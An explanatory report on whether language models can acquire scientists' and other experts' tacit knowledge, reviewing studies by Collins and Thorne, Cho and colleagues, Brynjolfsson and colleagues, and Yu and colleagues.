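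People could copy the frame without knowing why it helped. Scientists later explained its effect by inductance, the tendency of a conductor to oppose changes in current. In a simple circuit, where a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through a lead of inductance L, the current peaks after a time of (π/2)√(LC). Quadrupling the lead's inductance therefore doubles the delay, and if the pulse is too slow, the gas tends to break down into a spark instead of lasing. Mounting the capacitor in the frame kept the lead short, a detail that a circuit diagram doesn't show.

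Collins found that no scientist built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, or by learning from a go-between who had not built one. Even long contact with an experienced builder did not guarantee success. Visitors could not tell whether they had learned what they needed until they went home and tried to build a laser.

The length of the laser's lead was relational tacit knowledge, and people did eventually state it. Collins and Thorne accept that any piece of such knowledge can become explicit, but argue that there will always be more of it because scientists keep trying new things. The case is weaker evidence that a machine would have needed the visit. Physicists had understood inductance for more than a century, so a patient reader of the diagram could have listed lead length among the things that might matter. But the list would have been long, and somebody would have had to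 rebuild the laser several times to find out which item caused the problem.

### The paper that nobody would read

Towards the end of 2010 a university physicist who had published a paper in the journal *Progress in Physics* sent it to Collins. The physicist argued that the interferometers used to detect gravitational waves, which compare beams of light sent along two long arms, could not work because the light travelled through a vacuum. If he was right, an international effort costing a billion dollars could never have succeeded. The paper had the usual equations and figures, and a physicist in the field called it "professionally done".

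In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins reports that he emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, most of them senior, and none intended to study it further. Eight had never heard of the journal and nine had never heard of the author. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for the rejection and call nearly all of these judgements tacit. Collins supplied the reason about training, and the physicists supplied the rest. The right-hand column below covers how much of each a diligent outsider could have learned from written sources.

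| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could a reader of texts find it out? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Partly, from what the field cites |
| The style was subtly wrong | Perhaps, after reading many good and bad papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | Yes, its website describes its quarrel with orthodox science |
| They had never heard of the author | Yes, from how seldom the field cites him |
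| They had never met this or a similar article by him | Yes, in the same way |
| He had little record of scientific achievement | Yes, from his list of publications |
| The journal's authors mostly cited one another | Yes, though nobody can say how much is too much |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, long past its sell-by date | Yes, from the history of such attacks |

So most of the evidence was in writing. Some of the physicists looked the author up on the web, just as an outsider would, and Collins learned about the journal from its website. Their years in the field had given them a sense of which signs to look for and how heavily to weigh them, and had also made them quick. One had about 800 papers he thought were good but had not found time to read.

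A 1996 paper by Joseph Weber is a harder case for anyone who relies on texts. Weber had founded the search for gravitational waves, but by then his colleagues had rejected his claims to have found them. The paper reported a link between the signals he had claimed to detect and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked people in the field what they made of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. In 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of arXiv, the server where physicists post their papers. Weber was famous and had a long record, so several of the eight reasons did not apply to him. Physicists disregarded the paper because they had little trust in him, and they had not needed to say so in print.

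Collins and Thorne concede that a language model might happen to arrive at similar criteria from the statistics of what people write. They think physicists would not trust it to do so, because a filter based on what is usual would reject every new idea. The physicists' own habits carry some of the same risk, and two of them admitted that they might be missing an Einstein. But they could make exceptions, as when they listened to Weber's earlier claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone believed, because he had earned their respect.

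Reading without this background can lead to serious mistakes. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, urged members of parliament to consult the internet about the dangers of the HIV drug AZT. They would have found what looked like a lively controversy, but mainstream scientists had almost no disagreement about using a short course of the drug to stop mothers infecting their babies. Language models did better on a similar subject when Collins and Thorne asked a panel of them whether vaccines cause autism. Every one answered that they do not. But scientists have rejected that claim in writing many times, which they seldom do for an obscure paper on interferometers.

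### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne altered the Monty Hall puzzle to find out what models do when the written record has no answer. In the original, a game-show host has hidden a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept, because A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves two in three for B.

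In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, it could solve this version. Collins and Thorne suspect that it had learned from discussion of Fraser's example, or that its developers had corrected it by hand.

Collins and Thorne then invented a version of the Monty Hall game in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025 they tested 20 models on it, and all 20 recommended switching to B. The apocalypse appeared in some responses, but only as background or in a statement that the logic was unchanged. Ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne accepted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Anyone who wants a goat should stay with A, because the probability of a goat is two-thirds there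 and one-third at B. One person wanted to switch to C, where the goat was already visible.

The comparison that produced this striking contrast was not quite fair. The people had just heard the ordinary puzzle and its solution, so they had good reason to think that the apocalypse was there for a purpose. The models received only the altered question. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. One of those two was a plain "yes", perhaps from someone who, like the models, had missed the point. The question also includes nothing about what the contestant wants, and the models' advice, though it could have been more imaginative, was correct for anyone who still wanted the car.

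Other examples are harder to excuse. Nikhil Anand, a blogger, told the model GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent, as if this were the physicist Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that held them both, it described several trips, as in the old riddle with a wolf and a cabbage. Collins and Thorne call this "overshadowing", meaning that people have written so much about the standard version that the model answers that version even when the question has changed. Many people make a similar slip when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and answer "two" even though the ark was Noah's.

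*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes a main experiment that gave models fringe papers, but it also reports asking several models to write up a discovery for a journal. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had supposedly seen a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two models objected that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not detect such a pair because the frequency of its gravitational waves would be too low.

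A short calculation shows the problem with the frequency. If the black hole is not spinning, the waves reach roughly 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses before the final plunge. For this pair that is about 4.4 hertz, and LIGO can detect very little below 10 hertz. The formula and the limit on neutron stars are both in the published literature, so the models did not fail because they lacked access to conversation. They may have just followed the prompt, which asked them to write up the finding rather than check it. The paper acknowledges that writing such prompts took expertise and that the failures are perhaps not surprising.

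### Do models improve only because people write more?

Collins and Thorne conclude from these tests that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep solving new problems and writing down the solutions, which the models then absorb. They accept that better designs and training also help. But they doubt that models are gaining a general ability to reason, and say models will keep failing at anything people have not yet discussed in writing.

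They predict that because they have published the apocalypse puzzle, models will soon master it. But anyone who thinks models are becoming better reasoners would predict this too, so it would not settle the matter. A better test would be to write a set of puzzles, keep them secret, and try them on each new generation of models. If models improve only by absorbing published answers, later generations should do no better on these puzzles than earlier ones.

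Collins has tried something like this on a small scale. He kept Monty Hall's doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way in, leaving a trail that showed which doors they were behind. ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Perhaps it had learned from the version with glass doors that a contestant might be able to tell where the car is, but it still had to recognise the same idea in a very different form. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

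A more serious problem for their explanation is that AI systems have now proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. The systems drew on a great deal of human mathematics, as any mathematician does, but no change in the written record can account for a solution that was not in it. The chess network that Collins describes, which learns by playing against itself, also improves without anyone writing anything new about chess.

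### Settled sciences and new words

Collins answers that mathematics and chess are closed domains. He grants that a computer with clean data or fixed rules to work with can make discoveries that people have not made, and even some that they could never make. He includes solving mathematical problems and predicting how proteins fold among such cases.

He treats hypernormal sciences such as molecular biology, where researchers hardly argue about principles or methods, in much the same way. According to *Hypernormal Science and its Significance* (2023), knowledge in other domains spreads through meeting people, as fluency in a language does. Scientists in hypernormal fields still rely on tacit knowledge, but Collins and Thorne think much of the work in these fields consists of actions that people try to perform as a machine would. They contrast a military salute, which is the same movement every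 time, with a greeting, which has to suit the person and the occasion.

This concession is broad, and it could make Collins's position impossible to test. If he called a domain closed only after a machine had succeeded in it, no success could count against him. His account of hypernormal science suggests that anyone could judge this beforehand by checking whether newly qualified researchers still disagree about assumptions and methods. The check would have to be made for particular questions, because *Hypernormal Science and its Significance* warns against confusing a whole science with its typical domains. A molecular biologist may well face a question on which her colleagues are divided.

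Outside closed domains, scientists must decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins illustrates this with BACON, an AI program that people in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. One of these laws is that the square of a planet's orbital period, in years, equals the cube of its average distance from the sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. For Mars, the period is 1.881 and the distance is 1.524, and both 1.881² and 1.524³ are about 3.54. A program can find that pattern quickly once it has the right columns of numbers. Kepler had to work out his numbers from records of where the planets appeared in the sky, and decide which discrepancies were errors and which reflected how the planets actually moved.

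Collins adds that scientists who meet an unforeseen problem have to invent language to describe it together, as a community. The editors' summary of his article concludes that AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery unless it is involved with practising scientists. Collins is right that a word belongs to a language only once a group uses it. But this is a condition for getting a new concept accepted, and a lone human scientist has to meet it too. If a machine proposed a concept that physicists found useful, they could adopt it, and the machine would have contributed to the science.

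AI agents may also be starting to coin terms among themselves. Tony Thorne (2026; not the Thorne who wrote with Collins) discusses some examples in *Language and Innovation*, but his post is weak evidence because he asked ChatGPT to interpret them. In any case, two programs could come to share a private word for almost anything, whereas a new term in physics has to refer to something that other people's instruments can detect.

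### What the person on the spot knows

Policy lies at the other extreme from hypernormal science. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper may make his living by knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty. Such facts are scattered among millions of people and go out of date quickly. Statistics leave them out, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek thought that prices did much of the coordinating instead. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

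The knowledge Hayek describes differs somewhat from the kind Collins describes. Gravitational-wave physicists share theirs, so a newcomer can absorb it by joining them. Hayek's shipper may be the only person who knows about a particular half-empty vessel, so a newcomer wouldn't learn about it by joining a community of shippers. But the shipper could easily say what he knows if anyone asked.

An AI system advising on a lockdown would have the planner's problem without prices to help. How long people will stay at home depends on whose grandmother looks after the children, which employers will bend the rules, and whether the neighbours are already ignoring them. A system that could hold millions of conversations at once might collect far more of this information than any planning office of the 1940s. But people sometimes have reasons to mislead an official, as a business does when it wants an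 exemption. They also work some things out only when they have to. A shopkeeper may not discover that she can serve customers through a window until the government bars them from her shop.

### A sociologist among the physicists

Collins himself is the best evidence that an outsider can absorb a group's knowledge. After years of travelling to conferences with gravitational-wave physicists, he found he could discuss their work with them, although he could not do a calculation or help build a detector. He calls this interactional expertise, in contrast to the contributory expertise of those who do the work.

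In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a community needs both language and practice to develop its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding from the language alone. They cite Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, had used her case against Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but still denied that computers could be intelligent, because he thought nobody could socialise them. He and Evans admit that Sacks wrote about her for other purposes and that his account is not a reliable basis for their argument.

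They also print part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had nearly reached the required noise level, and that making the arms a hundred times longer would make up the difference. Collins could not do the physics, but he found a relevant gap in Barish's case by asking whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more light in the instrument. It had not, and the full-size version would need it. Barish agreed that the change might introduce new noise, though he thought removing it would be dull, hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle.

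*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes formal tests that Collins also took. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field, who knew that one of the two was Collins, tried to identify him. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The questions could not involve mathematics, so the judges were testing his understanding, not his ability to do research.

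Collins took a harder test in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked anonymous answers to eight questions, scoring each set out of 32. Specialists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' own department averaged 19, not far above two social scientists who knew his work, who scored 17. When two social scientists with no such background marked the answers, every group scored between 17 and 20. These markers could not tell the experts from the others, so members of the public may also struggle to judge a machine's answers.

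Interactional expertise partly supports the case for AI, because it implies that a system might understand a practice without a body or any experience of the work. But Collins learned by talking with specialists rather than reading their papers, and he thinks the difference is crucial. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, he calls immersion in specialists' talk the only way to keep up with the cutting edge.

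One of Collins's own mistakes suggests otherwise. A question in the 2015 test asked why a future detector should go underground. Collins answered that this would reduce the gravitational pull of shifting air on the mirrors, and thought the physicists had got it wrong. His answer was ten years out of date, because they had come to see tiny seismic ripples in the ground as the main problem. He documents the change with quotations from two review articles, from 2000 and 2011, so the newer view had been in print for years. A language model that had read the later review could have corrected him.

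Collins could fill the gaps in his technical knowledge with a few emails, but he minded more that he no longer knew the people. In September 2015, when the physicists were discussing what proved to be the first detection of gravitational waves, he saved emails from 45 of them but knew only about 20. When he remarked that one argument seemed very weird, a scientist replied that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the man who had made it, so he could not tell how seriously to take him. Such knowledge takes years to build up, and people have good reasons not to publish it.

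### Letting a model into the room

If models lack exposure to experts' talk, developers could try to supply it. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in a community such as the gravitational-wave physicists, where it might pick up understanding from conversation as Collins did. They think it would still lack, as Collins did, an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before entering the specialism. They also think the idea would be dangerous if the model learned from everybody's talk. Scientists limit who takes part in their discussions, and such a model would not have that protection.

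Under this concession, a machine could acquire the knowledge, but nobody has yet admitted one to the community or given it the right preparation. A model that has studied physics textbooks and worked through thousands of problems has had at least part of an apprenticeship, and more practice in calculation than Collins had.

It is uncertain whether a model needs to take part in a field's community. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) reviews a book in which Collins argued that AI must be embedded in society to master human language. About a decade before the review, Baum had asked AGI specialists whether AGI would need a physical robot body, a virtual one, or only a channel for text or speech. Most thought text or speech would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right but considered the question hard to resolve.

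The specialists have turned out to be largely right about everyday language. Collins now writes that language models seem to be members of language-speaking groups unless one looks very carefully, and they reached that point mostly by learning from text. A closed group of specialists is a harder test because its members produce much less text. A model could learn from recordings of their meetings, if they agreed to make them. But people speak differently when they are being recorded, and a physicist may not want to explain in front of a machine why nobody takes a certain colleague seriously.

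## Can tacit knowledge be learned from what experts write and do?

Physicists may not want a machine listening to their conversations, but experts also show their judgement in existing records. A teacher's replies to her pupils reflect her sense of what will help them, even if she never explains why she chose those words. If a machine can learn from such records, nobody has to put the expert's knowledge into words first.

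### The trouble with interviewing experts

Engineers who wanted a computer to do an expert's work used to begin by interviewing the expert. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) divides this traditional method into two stages. First, an interviewer draws out what the expert knows, for instance by asking her to think aloud while she works. Someone then turns her answers into a decision tree, a network of linked concepts or a set of if-then rules.

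The expert leaves out whatever she can't put into words. If the Dreyfus brothers were right, she also fills some of the gaps with beginners' rules that she no longer follows. The interviewer has to go back to her for each exception to a rule. The rule that fever means infection, for example, needs one exception for heatstroke and another for drug reactions. The work is so slow that an organisation can do it for only a small part of what its staff know, and the results may be out of date before anyone uses them.

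The economist David Autor saw this problem's effects in the labour market and in 2014 called it Polanyi's paradox. Programmers could not write instructions for tasks that people knew how to do only tacitly, so computers took over routine work such as data entry and bookkeeping, while work that needed judgement was much harder to automate.

A system that learns from examples doesn't require anyone to interview experts. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, give the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A language model will probably write something professional and conciliatory, although no programmer has defined either word or specified when such a tone is appropriate. It can do this because its training data includes many emails in which people turned down requests.

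Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, argues that AI can combine rules with acquired experience, and so could help more workers make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. It depends on how much of the experts' judgement a model can learn, and on whether it can pass it on.

AI developers can also rely too much on learning from examples. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati criticised this as "Polanyi's revenge". After AI learned tacit skills such as recognising faces from data, he wrote, its developers began to use data even where people could have told the machine what to do. He had heard that some companies were converting their standard procedures into examples so that a system could learn the procedures from them. Researchers had trained a network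 on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple rules. Kambhampati compared this approach to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company does things and insists on working it out by watching.

He also thought it made systems less safe, because a machine that shares no explicit knowledge with its users is hard to question or correct. For example, surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. Part of his complaint no longer applies to language models, because anyone can give one a written procedure to follow. But it is still hard to find out what a model has learned from its examples, and philosophers disagree about whether to call that knowledge.

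### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for tacit knowledge, which he placed between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed, as Cyc did. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside it. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform both to the rule that cats have pointed ears and to the rule that cats have slit pupils. If all the cats in the pictures have both features, we can't tell from the network's answers which one it uses, if either.

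Davies says a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour, even though nobody can read the rule directly from the system. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description.** The network's inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and names of cities clearly do.
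- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a meaning must produce their outputs through a shared mechanism. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" should both lead to "Paris" by way of the same internal component. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this condition.
- **Syntactic structure.** The network's internal representations of those inputs must have some property in common that engages the shared mechanism. Davies used "syntactic" for this physical property and did not mean grammar.

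Davies thought neural networks would fail the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all the patterns for "coffee" share.

Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close together. Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Researchers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, (0.9, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.5) have a cosine of about 0.99, while (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.9) have a cosine of about 0.10. A mechanism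 that responds to everything near (0.9, 0.4) would treat the first pair alike even though they are not identical.

This weakens Davies's condition but keeps the important part, that similar inputs reliably reach the same mechanism. Whether they do so in a real model has to be tested by experiment. Budding relies on work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 studied an early language model called GPT-J. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a factual sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought back the right answer. Certain middle layers seemed to matter most. They then changed the connection strengths in one of those layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

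After the researchers edited one sentence, the model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases as well, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were. This suggests that the model had not memorised sentences one by one, because the change would then have affected only the edited sentence. But another team later found that editing other layers worked about as well, so the method may not have located the mechanism correctly, and a single fact may be spread over several layers. Budding therefore calls the evidence preliminary.

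The Eiffel Tower's location is also an odd example of tacit knowledge, since anyone can state it. Davies uses the term for how a system holds what it knows, while Polanyi uses it for what a person can't say. A model that meets Davies's conditions may still lack a physicist's feel for a problem, but it has something more general than remembered sentences, and it would need that to answer a question nobody has answered before.

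Budding adds that people with the right tools may be able to find a rule in a network and describe it. So knowledge that experts could not state might become explicit after a machine has learned it.

### Guidance from 320 tutoring conversations

Cho and colleagues tried a more direct way to put tacit knowledge into words. They gave a language model records of what expert teachers had done and asked it to describe the thinking behind the teachers' actions.

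The records came from an earlier project on online math tutoring for first to fifth graders. Each one had a few lines of conversation ending in a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one, the tutor asked how many cookies Mike had left if he started with four and ate three, and the child answered ten. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point for responding. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

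The earlier project had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a framework with three steps. A tutor should work out what kind of error the child has made, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy. Apart from catch-all options, the framework lists six kinds of error, ten strategies and ten intentions, which makes 600 combinations, but it doesn't explain which combination suits a particular child. A novice given the framework is much like Ryle's chess pupil, who knows all the maxims but can't tell which one fits the position.

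Cho and colleagues put 320 of the conversations into a prompt for GPT-4o, as many as would fit, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking questions that help the child find the mistake, and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one set of guidance without seeing any conversations, and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps, as in the experts' framework.

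Cho and colleagues then recruited five groups of 100 people who had never tutored mathematics. Four groups each received one of the sets of guidance, and the fifth received none. Everyone saw three worked examples and then replied to five children's mistakes. After excluding people who had ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, the researchers compared the novices' replies with experts' replies to the same mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the gap is the experts' average score minus the novices'.

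| Guidance given to the novices | Novices analysed | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| Experts' own framework, from interviews | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in any form | 91 | −0.088 |

The gap between novices and experts was 0.517 points smaller with GPT-4o's eight steps than with the experts' framework. The novices with GPT-4o's steps scored slightly higher than the experts, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the two groups were equally good.

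The framework's format was probably part of its problem, because a menu of options is hard for a beginner to use. When GPT-4o had to fit what it found in the conversations into three steps, its guidance did no better than the experts'. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the nine plainly worded steps that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations did no better either. The novices benefited only when GPT-4o based its guidance on the experts' behaviour and was free to choose the form.

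The eight steps mostly made the replies warmer. They reduced the gap in caring by 0.818 points more than the experts' framework did, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.646). About 60 per cent of the replies from this group began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent in the group whose guidance GPT-4o wrote without the conversations. The novice in the cookie example also said "good try", but this did not help the child work out how many cookies were left.

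In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using different sets of guidance. Replies based on general tips from two university teaching websites scored about as high overall as replies based on the guidance from the conversations. They were at least as caring but less useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. So GPT-4o found something specific to teaching arithmetic, though Cho and colleagues could not show that it was more useful than what the experts had said in their interviews.

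The scoring is another weakness, since GPT-4o judged how well people had followed its own advice. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight experienced human tutors. GPT-4o and the tutors agreed fairly well on which replies were more caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) and less well on which were more useful (0.54). A model from another company produced a similar pattern when it scored the replies. But no child read the replies, so nobody knows whether the advice would have helped anyone learn arithmetic.

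Model capability also mattered. When Cho and colleagues repeated the test of written replies with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the guidance it extracted was worse than the experts' framework. With GPT-4o, guidance based on one to three conversations gave unreliable results. Larger samples gave consistently good results, though beyond a certain size, adding more conversations made little difference. This suggests that the model found patterns that recurred across conversations rather than copying particular replies.

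The step about acknowledging effort looked obvious once GPT-4o had written it down. Any of the four experts could have said it, and their framework included encouragement among its many options. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, which people leave unsaid because they don't realise that someone else needs to hear it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can recover such knowledge, but weaker evidence about skills that are hard to use even after someone has described them.

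### A call centre learns from its best workers

The largest field study of this kind of learning, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, covered 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses use a company's software. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. The best agents tended to ask more questions before diagnosing the problem, which took longer at first but made them less likely to try to solve the wrong one.

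The company introduced an assistant built on a GPT model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Its developers had trained it further on past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. During a chat, it suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. The agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

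Agents received the assistant at different times, which helped the economists to separate its effect from other changes. Their main model can be put in words as follows:

resolved chats per hour = the agent's usual level + an effect for the month + an effect for experience + β × AI + error

Here AI is 1 if the agent has the assistant that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the change associated with getting it. Agents who received the assistant resolved 2.0 chats an hour before and 2.5 after, a rise of 25 per cent. After allowing for other causes of that rise, such as growing experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated an average gain of 15 per cent.

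The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. One would expect this if the assistant was passing on the best agents' methods, since those agents already knew them.

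The software might also have helped beginners in more ordinary ways, by finding the right document or improving their English. Two further findings suggest that they learned something from it. When the software failed, agents still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. The language of less skilled agents also became more like that of skilled ones, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

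The study supports the claim that a model can learn skilled practice from records and pass it on to other people without anyone writing out what the best workers do. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The company had an enormous number of recorded chats, with labels marking which had ended well, and somebody had already solved most of the problems. When the assistant had too little training data for a situation, it made no suggestion to the agent.

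Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that if the top agents stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the model will have less to learn from when a new kind of problem appears. Nearly everyone at a company could end up working as well as its best agents once did, without anyone finding out how to do better. The top agents followed the assistant's advice more and more, although doing so made their chats slightly worse.

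### Steps that physicists leave out

Theoretical physics is closer to the open questions this report considers. Physicists often omit steps from their published arguments because other experts can fill them in, and students learn many of these steps from conversation. *Grading the Unspoken* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could supply the omitted steps.

They wrote 12 questions about quantum field theory, the framework that physicists use to describe particles and forces, and string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. Each question asked for the reasoning behind a claim that experts often state without explanation. An answer could earn one point at each of five levels:

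- a correct statement of the claim
- the key concepts
- a chain of reasoning that connects them
- the steps that experts usually leave out
- a bonus for further insight, such as explaining where the claim stops being true

One question was why a symmetry can break only in an infinitely large system. As a rough illustration, a magnet's atoms may all point up or all point down, although the laws of physics favour neither direction. In a finite quantum system, the "up" state can turn into the "down" state by tunnelling, so the state of lowest energy is a symmetrical mixture of both and the symmetry does not break. An answer would earn the point for reasoning if it explained this and added that tunnelling stops in an infinite system.

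To earn the point for omitted steps, it also had to explain why the lowest state must be symmetrical and how quickly tunnelling decreases as the volume grows. The rate falls roughly as e^(−cV), where V is the volume and c is a constant. If this factor is one in a thousand at one volume, it is one in a million at twice that volume, and it approaches zero as the volume grows without limit.

Seven of the ten models that Yu and colleagues tested stated all 12 claims correctly, and the other three got 11 right. The models differed far more in how often they supplied the omitted steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model from Google, supplied them for one of 12 questions, while Google's larger and newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 11. A test that counted only correct statements would not have shown this difference.

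Yu and colleagues paid particular attention to two questions they call conceptual hinges. To answer one, a model has to reframe the question before any calculation will help. The clearer example concerns the word "anomaly". Physicists often say that a symmetry with an anomaly holds in classical physics but fails in quantum physics. They also say they can use a symmetry and its anomaly to connect a quantum theory's behaviour at high and low energies. If the symmetry has failed, it seems they should not be able to use it.

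The apparent contradiction arises because "anomaly" has two meanings. One kind destroys the symmetry in the quantum theory. The other kind, named after the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, leaves the symmetry intact but prevents physicists from basing a force on it. A 't Hooft anomaly has the same value at high and low energies, so physicists can use it to connect the two.

| Model | Omitted steps supplied (of 12 questions) | Average score on local derivations (of 5) | Average score on hinge questions (of 5) |
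|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 3.75 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

Local derivations are questions that a model can answer by working forward within one framework. Yu and colleagues conclude that models in general struggle to reframe a problem, but in their results this seems to depend on the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did well on derivations and very badly on the hinges, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both.

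Yu and colleagues also added a hint to the question about anomalies, telling the model to consider whether the word had the same sense in both statements. Qwen3.5's score rose from 0 points to 4. It could evidently distinguish the two kinds of anomaly but had not applied the distinction without the hint. Most other models did at least as well with the hint as without it, although GPT-4.1 fell from 3 points to 1. The hint contained no physics but gave away most of the solution. Nobody can give such a hint for an open question, because nobody yet knows which distinction will matter.

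With only 12 questions, one answer changes a model's score by 0.08, so small differences between models mean little. The questions also weren't open, since physicists know the answers, and most of the omitted steps probably appear in textbooks or lecture notes that the models were trained on. The test therefore shows that a model can reassemble reasoning that experts leave out of their papers, which is part of a physicist's tacit knowledge, but not that it can work out reasoning nobody has done. The test also has little room left to measure progress, because a newer model could beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for omitted steps by at most one question.

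### What the records leave out

Unlike most scientific papers, the tutoring and call-centre records included poor work alongside good. GPT-4o could compare the novices' replies with the experts', and the call-centre assistant learned from failed chats as well as successful ones. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out that scientists almost never publish their dead ends. Scientists usually write their papers afterwards, as tidy accounts of what worked.

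When failures go unpublished, the less reliable method can look like the better one. Suppose laboratories have tried one method 100 times with 20 successes, and another 10 times with 8 successes. If they publish only the successes, the literature contains 20 reports in favour of the first method and 8 in favour of the second. The first looks better established, even though it worked 20 per cent of the time and the second worked 80 per cent of the time. People in the field may know this from talking to one another, but a model could not learn it from the published papers, even if it had read them all.

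Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose an experiment to find out how much information about failures matters. Developers would train one model only on what worked in some field and another on the failures too, then give both the same test. The results would be a better guide than general arguments about what machines lack, because they would measure the value of that information directly.

Much of the written record is also unavailable to developers. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate that developers can openly obtain, or have publicly agreed to license, a little under half of the roughly 170 million publications in one large database. Laboratory notebooks, equipment manuals and internal reports are even harder to find, and nobody knows how many there are. Some knowledge exists only in people's memories, and part of it is lost whenever a technician retires. Laboratories could record more of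 it, but they often have little reason to, because knowing what doesn't work gives them an advantage over their competitors.

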